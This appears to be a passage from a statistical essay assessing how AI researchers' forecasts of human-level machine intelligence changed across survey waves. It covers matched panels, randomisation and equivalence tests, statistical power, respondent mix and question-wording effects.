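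With so few people, these differences could be due to chance, but the loss of Asian-educated respondents is large enough to explain the four years. They were about 26% of the original group and 14% of those who replied again. If people with North American degrees had taken all their places, the average date would be about 0.12 × 44 = 5 years later. The true effect should be smaller, because some of the places went to people educated in Europe, whose forecasts fell in between.

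If the 49 had the same regional mix as the 84, only about seven of them studied in Asia. Weighting could restore the Asian-educated group's original share, but those seven people would then represent more than a quarter of the 2016 respondents.

Attrition related to changes in respondents' forecasts is harder to rule out. A researcher who left a university for an AI company, for example, might lose the old email address and also come to expect faster progress. Losing such people would bias the remaining sample's forecasts towards later dates. Someone who had grown sceptical of the whole subject might delete the invitation, which would bias the forecasts towards earlier dates. The 2016 answers cannot show which was more common.

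The combined forecast of the 49 moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. If the other 210 people who gave an HLMI answer in 2016 had moved their dates just over three years earlier on average, that would have been enough to cancel the change in the whole group's forecast.

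## What 49 matched pairs can show about a change of opinion

The panel's forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57, even though three of the original 46 years had passed.

Zhang and colleagues used their median-of-parameters method for both years. The 2019 dates are later at every level of probability, and the gap is wider for dates further in the future.

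| Chance of HLMI | Date from 2016 answers | Date from 2019 answers | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2037 | 2042 | 5 years |
| 30% | 2050 | 2060 | 10 years |
| 50% | 2062 | 2076 | 14 years |
| 70% | 2077 | 2097 | 20 years |
| 90% | 2105 | 2134 | 29 years |

A 14-year shift across the whole field would be a major change of opinion. But forecasts for events decades away involve a lot of guesswork, and someone asked twice in one week might well give two different dates. Analysts therefore have to compare the 14 years with the shifts that such inconsistency alone would produce in a group of 49 people.

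### Could inconsistent answers explain the gap?

A **randomisation test** measures how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Suppose five people change their forecasts by +4, +6, +10, +12 and −2 years, an average of +6. If nothing systematic happened between the waves, each person could just as easily have given their two answers in the opposite order, which would turn +10 into −10. *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains that an analyst can recompute the average for every possible combination of signs. Five people have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and in four of them the average is at least six years in either direction, so the p-value is 4/32 = 0.125. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

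Even if all five people had moved their forecasts later, the two-sided p-value would be 2/32 = 0.0625, so five pairs are too few for this kind of test to reach significance at the 5% level. Of the 18 milestones in the 2019 panel, 11 had five pairs or fewer. Zhang and colleagues sensibly tested all the milestones together, and their randomisation tests gave p-values above 0.6.

With 49 people there are about 560 trillion combinations, so analysts draw a few thousand at random. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), a protocol for judging small improvements, gives the usual formula:

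p = (1 + number of shuffles with a gap at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The test works with any measure of the gap, and Zhang and colleagues used two. The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic** is the largest vertical distance between the two combined curves. It is 18.7 percentage points, around 2075, when the 2016 curve is at 67.5% and the 2019 curve is at 48.8%. The **Wasserstein metric** is the area between the curves, which the analysts measured from 2019 to 2080. It was 6.46, equivalent to an average gap of 10.6 percentage points over those 61 years.

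| Measure of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein metric | 0.101 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, two-sided | 0.111 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, one-sided | 0.061 |

About one shuffle in ten produced a gap as large as the real one. The one-sided test gives a lower p-value because it counts only gaps toward later dates. That is appropriate if the analysts had reason to expect later dates before they saw the answers. After three years of rapid AI progress, it would have been at least as natural to predict earlier dates, so the two-sided result is the better guide.

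The choice of 2080 as an end point also affects the result. By then the 2019 curve has reached only 54%, and the two curves are still 18 points apart. The tests therefore omit the part of the forecast where the dates moved furthest, and their p-values cover only some of the change shown in the table. Omitting that part is reasonable because the far end of each curve depends heavily on the assumed gamma shape.

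A low p-value would not necessarily have meant that people expected HLMI later. *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes permutation tests, which shuffle labels in this way, as a tool for assessing whether two distributions are equal. Two curves with the same 50% date can still differ in steepness, and both of Zhang and colleagues' measures would register that difference.

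### Different results from the two framings

The combined dates hide a disagreement between the 27 people given the fixed-probabilities framing and the 22 given the fixed-years framing.

| Question | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 17 | 20 | 75 | 42 |
| Years until 50% likely | 47 | 40 | 453 | 125 |
| Years until 90% likely | 97 | 100 | 11,315 | 625 |
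| Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% | 21% | 11% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% | 42% | 25% |

In the fixed-years group, every median and mean probability fell by about 40% or more, so these people had come to think HLMI less likely within each period. In the fixed-probabilities group, however, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI became shorter, while the median waits for 10% and 90% became slightly longer.

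In calendar dates, the fall from 47 to 40 years is a move from 2063 to 2059, so three of the seven years are just the passage of time. The same group's 10% date moved from 2033 to 2039 and its 90% date from 2113 to 2119. For the fixed-years group, the 40-year deadline moved from 2056 to 2059, so people whose beliefs had not changed should have given a slightly higher probability the second time. The panel's combined 2016 curve rises by about five percentage points over those three years, so the fall from 22% to 10% understates how far the fixed-years group moved towards later dates.

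Zhang and colleagues tested each group separately with a version of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks people's changes by size and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases. Pairs with no change do not contribute, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes for tests based on the signs of differences. This can shrink a small sample further when many people answer in round numbers. Because each person gave three answers that tend to move together, they used a clustered version of the test, which does not treat the 66 pairs of answers from 22 people as independent.

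The p-value was 0.026 for the fixed-years group and 0.86 for the fixed-probabilities group. The tests appear to use the raw answers, so the 0.86 comes from comparing waiting times. Finding no change in waiting times is compatible with the predicted dates having moved three years later.

It is tempting to conclude that the panel did change its mind and that only the fixed-years question detected it. There are two reasons to be careful. The organisers assigned the framings at random, so there is no obvious reason for opinion to have moved in one group and not the other. And a significant result in one group alongside a non-significant result in the other does not show that the groups differ. The test statistics were equivalent to 2.23 standard errors towards later dates in the fixed-years group and 0.18 in the other. The difference between them is

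(2.23 − 0.18) / √2 = 1.45 standard errors,

which has a p-value of about 0.15. Combining the two groups instead gives (2.23 + 0.18) / √2 = 1.70 and a p-value of about 0.09, close to the randomisation tests on the whole panel.

Running several tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing had changed, two independent tests at the 5% level would have a 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95²) of producing at least one significant result. With two tests, a Holm correction requires the smaller p-value to be below 0.025, which the fixed-years result narrowly misses at 0.0257. So small a miss shouldn't decide what anyone believes, but it shows that the evidence from this group is weak on its own.

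A third test of this type compared the panel's milestone forecasts in the fixed-probabilities framing and found that the panel predicted longer waits in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.04). This result is harder to interpret because the milestone questions had changed since 2016. The test also treated each person's forecasts for different milestones as independent, although someone who became more cautious about one milestone probably became more cautious about others.

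### What a single extreme answer can do

The 2016 mean of 11,315 years for a 90% chance of HLMI comes from only 27 people, whose answers add up to about 305,500 years. A single answer of 300,000 years would account for almost all of that total and leave the other 26 people with an average of about 210 years. By 2019 the mean had fallen by more than ten thousand years, to 625, while the median had risen from 97 years to 100. The fall in the mean could therefore reflect one extreme answer rather than a general change of opinion.

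An outlier this large can ruin a randomisation test that uses the mean. Suppose one person shortens their forecast by 290,000 years and the other 26 each lengthen theirs by five. Whatever signs the shuffles assign, the total is close to plus or minus 290,000 and at least as large in absolute value as the observed total. The p-value is therefore 1, even though 26 of the 27 people moved in the same direction.

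The Wilcoxon test avoids this problem because the extreme change only gets the highest rank, 27, just above the next person's 26. Taking the median of the fitted parameters also limits any one person's influence. Another option is to compare the logarithms of the waiting times. A change from 20 years to 40 then counts the same as one from 200 to 400, which is probably closer to how people think about the distant future.

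### How precise is a comparison of pairs?

Matched pairs are useful because they compare each person's later answer with their own earlier one. If sceptics give late dates in both waves, subtracting one answer from the other cancels out their scepticism.

How much this helps depends on how consistent people are. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers, assumed equal in both waves, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's first and second answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first answers predict the second ones perfectly, and a correlation of 0 that they are no help at all. The variance of one person's change is

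σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ),

so the variance of the average change among n people is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n.

For two separate samples of m₁ and m₂ people, the answers are independent and the variance of the difference between the averages is

σ²(1/m₁ + 1/m₂).

In the main samples, 259 people answered the HLMI question in 2016 and 289 gave usable forecasts for the corresponding question in 2019. The 49 pairs are as precise as these two samples if

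2(1 − ρ) / 49 = 1/259 + 1/289 = 0.00732,

which gives ρ = 0.82. If people are less consistent than that, comparing the two large samples gives a smaller margin of error, though it can't separate a change of opinion from a change in who answered.

| Correlation between a person's two answers | Pairs needed to match samples of 259 and 289 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 273 |
| 0.4 | 164 |
| 0.6 | 109 |
| 0.8 | 55 |
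| 0.82 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 27 |

Zhang and colleagues do not report the correlation for HLMI dates. But their results for another question allow a rough estimate of how consistent the panel was. In both years, 68 people gave probabilities for five outcomes of HLMI, from extremely bad (scored −2) to extremely good (+2), and the analysts calculated each person's expected score. The average in 2016 had a standard error of 0.086, which implies a standard deviation of 0.086 × √68 = 0.71. The average change had a standard error of 0.092, which implies a standard deviation of 0.092 × √68 = 0.76 for individual changes. If the spread of answers was the same in both years, then

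0.76² = 2 × 0.71² × (1 − ρ),

and ρ is about 0.43.

People may be more consistent about dates than about outcomes, particularly if the analyst works with logarithms. Still, 0.43 is far below 0.82. At 0.43, matching the precision of the main samples would take about 156 pairs, over three times the panel's 49.

The correlation also matters for interpreting the randomisation tests. A test uses the pairing only if it randomly swaps each person's two forecasts. Pooling all 98 forecasts and randomly splitting them into two groups ignores who gave them. Zhang and colleagues don't say which method they used to compare the panel's combined curves. If they pooled the forecasts and the true correlation was 0.4, their test would have overstated the standard error by about 29%, and swapping within pairs might have given a p-value nearer 0.03 than 0.10. But they also mention a separate test of changes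 within individuals, which was not significant either, so this possibility deserves little weight. Publishing that test's p-value would help settle the question.

### The smallest change the panel could detect

The **power** of a test is its chance of finding a significant result when a real change of a given size has occurred. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the average change must then be about 2.80 standard errors, which is the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for power. The minimum detectable change is therefore

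2.80 × σ × √(2(1 − ρ) / n).

The formula requires a value for σ. In the 2023 ESPAI, according to Adamczewski, the 15th percentile of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI was 7 years and the 85th percentile was 50 years. A normal distribution with the same gap between those percentiles would have a standard deviation of about 21 years. The 2016 answers were probably more spread out, because people expected longer waits. The panel's median was 47 years in 2016, compared with 20 in 2023. If the spread was proportional to the median, σ for 2016 would be about 49 years.

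The following table shows the minimum detectable change for 49 pairs with three illustrative values of σ.

| Correlation | σ = 20 years | σ = 40 years | σ = 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 years | 18 years | 26 years |
| 0.6 | 7 years | 14 years | 21 years |
| 0.8 | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |

With a standard deviation of 40 years and a correlation of 0.4, the smallest change detectable with 80% power is 2.80 × 40 × √(1.2 / 49) = 17.5 years. A real 14-year change would more likely than not reach significance, but with less than 80% power. If the standard deviation were 60 years, the same change would probably not reach significance, even at a correlation of 0.6.

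Neither σ nor ρ is known for this panel. A conventional standard deviation may not be a sensible summary, since one answer of several hundred thousand years can make it enormous. The formula also describes an average of individual changes, whereas the 14-year shift comes from curves with median parameters. The table is useful for planning a survey, but it can't be used to determine exactly how sensitive this one was.

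The published p-values allow another rough estimate. If the 14-year shift behaved like a normally distributed estimate with a p-value of 0.10, it would be 1.64 standard errors from zero, so its standard error would be about 14 / 1.64 = 8.5 years. The minimum detectable change would be 2.80 × 8.5 = 24 years. To detect a 14-year change with 80% power, the organisers would have needed about

49 × (24 / 14)² = 144 pairs.

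That is more than half of the 259 people who answered the HLMI question in 2016. The estimate is approximate because the p-values are for the difference between whole curves, not between 50% dates. But like the table, it suggests that the panel could reliably detect only very large changes.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "stable"

With so little statistical power, a non-significant result was likely whether or not opinion had changed. The data are compatible with no change, but the p-value doesn't show which other changes they are also compatible with.

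A confidence interval does. Using the rough standard error of 8.5 years, the 95% interval for the panel's shift is

14 ± 1.96 × 8.5, or about −3 to +31 years.

The same data are therefore consistent with the forecast moving slightly earlier, staying the same or moving later by three decades. Zhang and colleagues could calculate a proper interval by bootstrapping, as they did for their combined curves. They would draw 49 people at random from the 49, allowing repeats, keep each person's two answers together, and recalculate the shift between the combined dates. Repeating this thousands of times would show how much the 14-year shift depends on who happened to be in the panel.

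To claim that opinion was stable, analysts need an **equivalence test**. They set a margin for changes too small to matter, ideally before seeing the answers, then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within it. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

Suppose the organisers regard any shift of less than five years as unimportant. The panel would show stability only if its 90% interval lay within five years of zero, but the interval runs from about 0 to 28 years. Even if the observed shift had been zero, the interval would have extended 14 years in each direction. If σ were 40 years, ρ were 0.4 and no change had occurred, the organisers would need about 660 pairs for an 80% chance of establishing stability within five years, almost twice the number of people who answered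 the entire 2016 survey. With a margin of ten years, they would need about 165 pairs.

The panel comes much closer to showing that opinion was stable on whether HLMI would be good or bad. The average expected score was 0.48 in 2016 and fell by 0.006 by 2019, with a standard error of 0.092. The 90% interval for the change runs from −0.16 to +0.15, on a scale where one point separates "more or less neutral" from "on balance good". If the analysts had decided in advance that a change smaller than 0.2 points did not matter, they could have concluded that the average had not changed by an important amount.

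Individual scores changed with a standard deviation of 0.76 points, so many people gave noticeably different answers in the two waves. Some presumably changed their minds, while others answered a vague question inconsistently. The matched pairs show that these changes cancelled out in the group average, which two separate samples could not have revealed.

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the "small size of our panel sample", and in their conclusion they say that the sample makes changes within respondents difficult to test. They suggest following larger samples for longer, partly to find out whether the move towards later dates is real. Yet they open the same conclusion by saying that the study "points to the stability of forecasts", and they include the panel's non-significant change in the discussion that follows. The panel's result cannot support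 a claim of stability if the panel was too small to detect a 14-year change.

The abstract also goes too far in describing the change as not significant "likely due to" the small sample, because this suggests that a larger sample would have confirmed it. A larger sample might instead have shown that the 14 years were mostly noise. The panel's combined date moved 14 years later, but the study can't establish whether opinion changed.

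Under the decision rule in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, researchers can claim an improvement only if the confidence interval lies above zero and the p-value is below 0.05. This is a reasonable protection against reporting changes that did not happen. Failing to meet the rule does not establish that nothing changed, although the two are easily confused.

### Answering for the second time

People who give an extreme answer once usually give a less extreme one the next time. This is **regression to the mean**. Part of any extreme answer is likely to come from a passing mood, a misread question or a careless guess, and people are unlikely to repeat it exactly. If the average and the spread stay the same, the expected second answer is

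average + ρ × (first answer − average).

Suppose a panel's average forecast is 50 years in both waves and the correlation between waves is 0.4. People who first said 80 years will say 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 62 on average, and people who first said 20 will say 38. An analyst who studies the two groups separately could report that the sceptics shortened their forecasts by 18 years and the optimists lengthened theirs by 18. Experts would seem to be converging, even though the spread of answers had not changed.

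Regression to the mean biases the average change when analysts choose people because of their first answers, or when the people who return happened to give unusual ones. It does not do so when the panel is a random sample of everyone who answered first. In 2016, the 49 gave somewhat later dates than the full sample. If that gap came entirely from temporary errors, their later forecast should have moved back towards the full sample's date, but there would be no reason to expect this if the gap reflected lasting differences, such as where people had studied. Regression to the mean would not produce a 14-year move further away in either case, so it is a poor explanation for the main result. It may well explain much of the fall in the mean wait for a 90% chance, from 11,315 years to 625.

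Taking part in the first survey can also affect answers to the second, which survey researchers call **panel conditioning**. Someone who had never thought about HLMI before 2016 may have started reading about it because of the survey. Their new forecast would then reflect a real change of opinion that colleagues who never took part did not share. Others may remember their old answer and repeat it to appear consistent, which would raise the correlation between the waves and make the panel look more precise while hiding real changes.

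Respondents may also have seen the results of the 2016 survey, which became highly cited. The panel's forecast was already 2062, so moving towards the published date of 2061 should have barely changed it. The actual move to 2076 gives no sign that people copied the published result, though some individuals may have done so.

Organisers can measure panel conditioning by asking returning respondents and newcomers the same question at the same time. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a difference between their answers shows the effect of having taken part before. This comparison was not possible for HLMI dates in the 2019 survey, because the newcomers received the human-level definition. The newcomers' combined date of 2060 was 16 years earlier than the panel's, but the easier definition and the panel's different mix of regions could both have contributed.

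The two groups' questions were a little more alike on whether HLMI would be good or bad. Both groups rated the same five outcomes, but they again saw different definitions. The returning respondents' average score was 0.15 points lower, with a standard error of 0.10. That difference is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.35 to +0.05, so having taken part before could still have had a moderate effect.

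AI Impacts made a better test possible in 2022. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave those who replied the same questions they had answered before, while newcomers to the 2022 ESPAI received the original HLMI definition. Comparing the two groups could show whether earlier participation affects forecasts, if analysts adjust for differences in who returned. AI Impacts' 2022 results page describes this matched panel but reports no findings from it.

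## Comparing different samples from different years

The best-known claims that AI researchers have changed their minds come from repeated cross-sections, which survey a new sample each time. These samples are much larger than the panel of 49. The difference between two waves' combined forecasts is an estimate of how far the field's opinion has moved, but other factors can also change the forecast.

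The field's opinion can change without any individual changing their mind, if newcomers expect HLMI sooner than the people they replace. Survey results may also differ between years when the field's opinion has not changed, because different kinds of people reply, the organisers reword a question, or the analysts clean and combine the answers differently.

### From 2016 to 2019

Zhang and colleagues compared their main 2019 sample with the 2016 ESPAI, using their own median-of-parameters method for both. The date for a 50% chance moved from 2058 to 2060, the 10% date from 2032 to 2034, and the 90% date from 2106 to 2107. Because the surveys were three years apart, the expected wait for a 50% chance fell by only one year, from 42 to 41.

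A randomisation test on the area between the curves gave a p-value of 0.29 when the recontacted people were included, and 0.60 when the test used only those who had answered the new human-level question. The 0.60 is more relevant to the forecast's move from 2058 to 2060, because the recontacted people answered a different question and some of them are also in the 2016 data. Without them, the curves were on average only 2.9 percentage points apart between 2019 and 2080.

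Zhang and colleagues interpret this as stable opinion, but the 2019 definition was easier to meet than the 2016 one, which should make the predicted date earlier. The 2019 wording also left out the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that omission could make the date later.

Nobody knows the net effect of the new wording. If the easier definition made the date ten years earlier, the 2019 sample would have answered the original question with 2070 rather than 2060. Opinion would then have moved 12 years later since 2016, close to the 14-year shift in the panel. If respondents paid little attention to the definition, opinion barely moved. AI Impacts therefore describes much of the 2019 data as "not directly comparable" with the ESPAI. The organisers could have avoided this problem by giving a random half of the new sample the old definition. They could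 then have compared that half with the 2016 sample, and compared the two halves to measure the effect of the new wording.

Forecasts for particular milestones are even harder to compare because the question changed. The 2016 survey asked when each milestone would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when it would be publicly achieved. The 2019 sample gave an earlier date than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 milestones, and the date for writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues argue that because public achievement is a higher bar than feasibility, an earlier date makes it certain that beliefs had changed.

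That conclusion is too strong, because another change could have made the dates earlier. In 2019, the fixed-years version asked about shorter periods, and respondents may treat the periods offered as a hint about what is reasonable. The statistical evidence is also mixed. A joint test across the milestones was significant at the 1% level with the Wasserstein metric but not significant with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

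Forecasts in the later ESPAI waves, which used the same periods as the 2016 survey, moved in the opposite direction. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates and three had earlier ones. Researchers may have grown more optimistic by 2019 and less so afterwards, but the changed questions explain the difference at least as well.

### The ESPAI waves of 2016, 2022 and 2023

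The ESPAI used the same HLMI definition in every wave. Its question about the full automation of labour also stayed nearly the same.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
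| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Answers on full automation | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The date from the 2016 survey is 2061 here and 2058 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison only because the two teams combined the answers differently. The published dates of 2061, 2060, 2060 and 2047 do not form a single series of four surveys, because the 2019 figure comes from a different question and method.

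The figure from the 2022 survey also changed, from 2059 when AI Impacts first published it to 2060 after what Grace and colleagues call small code changes and improvements to data cleaning. This cut the reported change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys from two years to one. Because the revision was as large as the remaining difference, the two surveys are best treated as giving the same date.

AI Impacts also wrote that the 2022 forecast was "about eight years shorter" than the 2016 one, referring to the expected wait, which fell from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years passed between the surveys, so the predicted date moved only about two years earlier.

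The forecasts from these two waves did not all move in the same direction. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for the full automation of labour moved 26 years later, and the 10% date for HLMI moved four years later. The full automation question had 97 answers in one wave and 202 in the other, so some of that shift may be noise. Together, the timing questions give no clear sign that researchers expected faster or slower progress in 2022 than in 2016.

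Opinion did change on another subject. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. The 2016 figure comes from 167 people and the 2022 figure from 263, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 167 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 263) ≈ 4.8 percentage points.

The rise of 19 points is about four standard errors, too large to blame on chance. In 2023 the share was 70%.

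### The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023

The largest change in the ESPAI's HLMI forecast took place in about 15 months, when the 50% date moved from 2060 to 2047. The earlier survey closed in August 2022, and the next one opened in October 2023. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two open letters about the dangers of AI attracted wide publicity.

Grace and colleagues compared **trimmed means** to check whether chance could explain the drop. A trimmed mean is the average after discarding a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers. Suppose five people expect to wait 5, 15, 20, 30 and 40 years, and a sixth answers "never", which the 2023 team entered as 100 million years. The ordinary mean is almost 17 million years, but it falls to about 26 years without the highest and lowest answers.

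The comparison is called Yuen's test. Its statistic is

t = (T₁ − T₂) / √(d₁ + d₂),

where T₁ and T₂ are the trimmed means of the two waves. For each wave,

d = (n − 1)s² / (h(h − 1)),

where n is the number of answers and h is the number left after trimming. The variance s² comes from a version of the data in which each discarded answer takes the value of the nearest remaining one. In the bootstrap version that Grace and colleagues used, the computer draws many samples from the data to find out how large t would become by chance.

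The trimmed mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022 (p = 0.0001), so sampling error is a very poor explanation for the drop. The size of the drop is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years.

The test measures waiting times, so part of the change is the time that passed between waves. A researcher who predicted the same date in both waves would have given a wait about 1.25 years shorter in the second. Subtracting this leaves a change of a little over 11 years in the predicted date.

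It also covers only people in the fixed-probabilities framing. The evidence for the other half, who were given the fixed-years framing, is less direct but agrees with it. In 2023 the fixed-years group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The fixed-years framing produced later dates than the combined forecast in 2022, so its estimate must have fallen by more than three years.

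A larger sample in 2023 would barely have narrowed the interval. If individual answers were equally spread out in both waves, the 461 people from 2022 would account for

(1/461) / (1/461 + 1/1,714) = 79%

of the variance in the difference between the averages. Even an unlimited number of respondents in 2023 would have reduced the standard error by only 11%. Anyone planning a series of surveys should therefore avoid having one very small wave, because it limits every comparison that includes it.

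### Smaller changes for particular tasks

The two waves shared 32 questions about particular tasks. The combined forecast moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11. If each forecast had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 11% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of an overall shift.

The size of the changes is more informative. On average, the 50% date moved one year earlier, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years across the 32 tasks. Grace and colleagues give a standard error of 0.18 years, but that standard deviation implies 0.35 (2.0 / √32). With the larger figure, the 95% interval for the average shift runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 years. It should probably be wider, because each respondent answered four task questions and one person's answers are unlikely to be independent.

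In the fixed-probabilities group, Yuen's test found significantly shorter waits for seven of the 32 tasks and significantly longer waits for none. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results among 32 tests at the 5% level. None of the seven remains significant after a Holm correction, because the smallest p-value, 0.0038 for writing a bestseller, is above the required 0.05 / 32 = 0.0016. The results are better evidence of a general move towards earlier dates than of a change for any particular task.

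The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the tasks moved by one year. This is partly because most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates had little room to fall. Different starting waits also affect comparisons between HLMI and the full automation of labour, whose date moved by 48 years. The changes were much closer as a share of the expected wait, which fell by about 35% in each case, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for full automation.

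### Did the new venues cause the drop?

If authors at the four venues added in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than NeurIPS and ICML authors did, adding them would have made the forecast earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.

Grace and colleagues found that the 50% dates for HLMI differed by only a quarter of a year between the original and added venues. For most tasks the difference was less than seven months. For full automation it was 6.3 years, which is still small compared with the 48-year drop in that date. The added venues therefore explain little of the change.

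This check does not account for other differences between the waves. According to AI Impacts, the organisers added new questions in 2023 and changed the order and flow of the questions, and an earlier question can influence the answer to a later one. The 2022 survey was open for more than seven weeks, but most people invited in 2023 had nine days to respond. The share of respondents who finished rose from 73% to 95%.

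The finishing rate matters most for questions near the end. The share of people giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. But only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered that question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If everyone missing in 2022 would have given less than 10%, the 2022 figure would have been 0.48 × 559 / 738 = 36%, and concern would not have fallen. This assumption is extreme, but a milder version could account for part of the apparent fall.

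### Separating changed opinions from a changed mix of people

Analysts can measure the effect of a changing mix of respondents if they know which groups people belong to. Let w be a group's share of the sample and m its average forecast, with subscripts for the two waves. A bar means the average of the two waves. The change in the overall average is then

M₂ − M₁ = Σ w̄(m₂ − m₁) + Σ m̄(w₂ − w₁).

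The sums run over all the groups. The part with m₂ − m₁ measures changes of opinion within groups, and the part with w₂ − w₁ measures changes in the groups' shares.

The invented figures below again use region of first degree as the example. In them, people who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else, the same gap as in the 2023 survey.

| | First wave | Second wave |
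|---|---|---|
| Share educated in Asia | 30% | 40% |
| Their average date | 2050 | 2040 |
| Everyone else's average date | 2061 | 2051 |
| Overall average date | 2057.7 | 2046.6 |

The overall date moves 11.1 years earlier. Ten of those years come from changes within the groups, since each group's forecast moved ten years earlier. The other 1.1 years (0.10 × 11) come from the larger share of Asian-educated respondents.

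A ten-point rise in the share of Asian-educated researchers would therefore explain only about 1.1 years of a 13-year drop. Even going from a sample with no Asian-educated researchers to one made up entirely of them would move the date by only 11 years, so a change in this share can't explain the whole drop.

When the change between surveys is small, the mix of respondents can matter a great deal. In 2016, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those educated in North America. Suppose the Asian-educated share rose by ten percentage points between 2016 and 2022, and that this group expected HLMI 20 years sooner than the rest, on average over the two waves. The change in mix alone would make the overall date two years earlier. Since the reported date moved only one year earlier, forecasts within the groups would have moved one year later on average.

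For the ESPAI, the formula is exact if m is a group's average probability of HLMI by a particular year, because the combined curve is an average of probabilities. It is only approximate for the 50% dates. With Zhang and colleagues' method, it is not exact for either, because the median of a whole sample is not generally a weighted average of its groups' medians.

Analysts can also use the formula only for traits they have recorded. Interest in AI may have affected who replied after the release of ChatGPT, for instance, and no list of authors records that. The formula for non-response bias shows how large such an effect would have to be. If respondents and non-respondents had the same average forecast in 2022, and nobody changed their mind, a 13-year drop would require the 2023 respondents to expect HLMI

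13 / 0.85 = 15.3 years

sooner than the people who did not reply. That is larger than the gap between regions in 2023, so it is unlikely that changes in who replied produced the whole drop. A five-year gap is easier to imagine and would account for about four years of it.

Most of the 13-year difference therefore probably reflects a real change in the field's opinion. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious explanation, but the main evidence for it is their timing. The survey had no questions about why respondents chose their dates or whether they would have answered differently a year earlier.

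Further waves can help distinguish a lasting change from a temporary reaction or an unusual sample. In 2024, AI Impacts asked another set of authors almost identical questions, so comparing 2023 with 2024 avoids many of the problems with the 2019 survey. A return towards 2060 would suggest that the 2023 forecast was partly a temporary reaction, while another date near 2047 would make that less likely.

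### Wording can matter more than the year

In 2023, respondents given the fixed-years framing put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those given the fixed-probabilities framing put it 17 years away. The organisers assigned the framings at random, so the 17-year gap comes from the way they asked the question. This gap is larger than the 13-year change between waves.

The framing also had a large effect in 2019. Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed-probabilities framing made forecasts 57% shorter, but they appear to have misread their own regression. They used the logarithm of the forecast, so a coefficient of −0.570 means a reduction of 1 − e^(−0.570) = 43%. This is fairly close to the 50% difference in 2023.

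The gap between HLMI and the full automation of labour is much larger. It was 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and about 70 in 2023, when the 50% dates were 2047 and 2116. Yet the two events are nearly the same, since machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause but offer several possibilities. Respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the HLMI question. Before the question on full automation, they consider four jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then name a job they think would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a difficult job may make full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also think about when employers would adopt the machines, although they are asked to consider only feasibility.

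The 2023 survey included a third way to estimate when AI would reach human-level abilities. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. The comparison is only rough, because progress in one area is not the same as progress on every task.

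These differences make it unwise to quote 2047 as the date by which researchers expect machines to outperform people, but they affect comparisons between waves less. If a question's wording makes every forecast ten years later in both waves, the difference between the waves stays the same.

The effect of wording does not fully cancel out between surveys if it changes forecasts by a percentage instead of a fixed number of years. Suppose the fixed-years framing doubles everyone's expected wait. If the wait fell from 26 years to 17 in the fixed-probabilities framing, it would fall from 52 to 34 in the fixed-years framing, so the same change of opinion would appear as nine years in one and 18 in the other. The direction and rough proportion of a change are therefore more reliable than its exact size in years.

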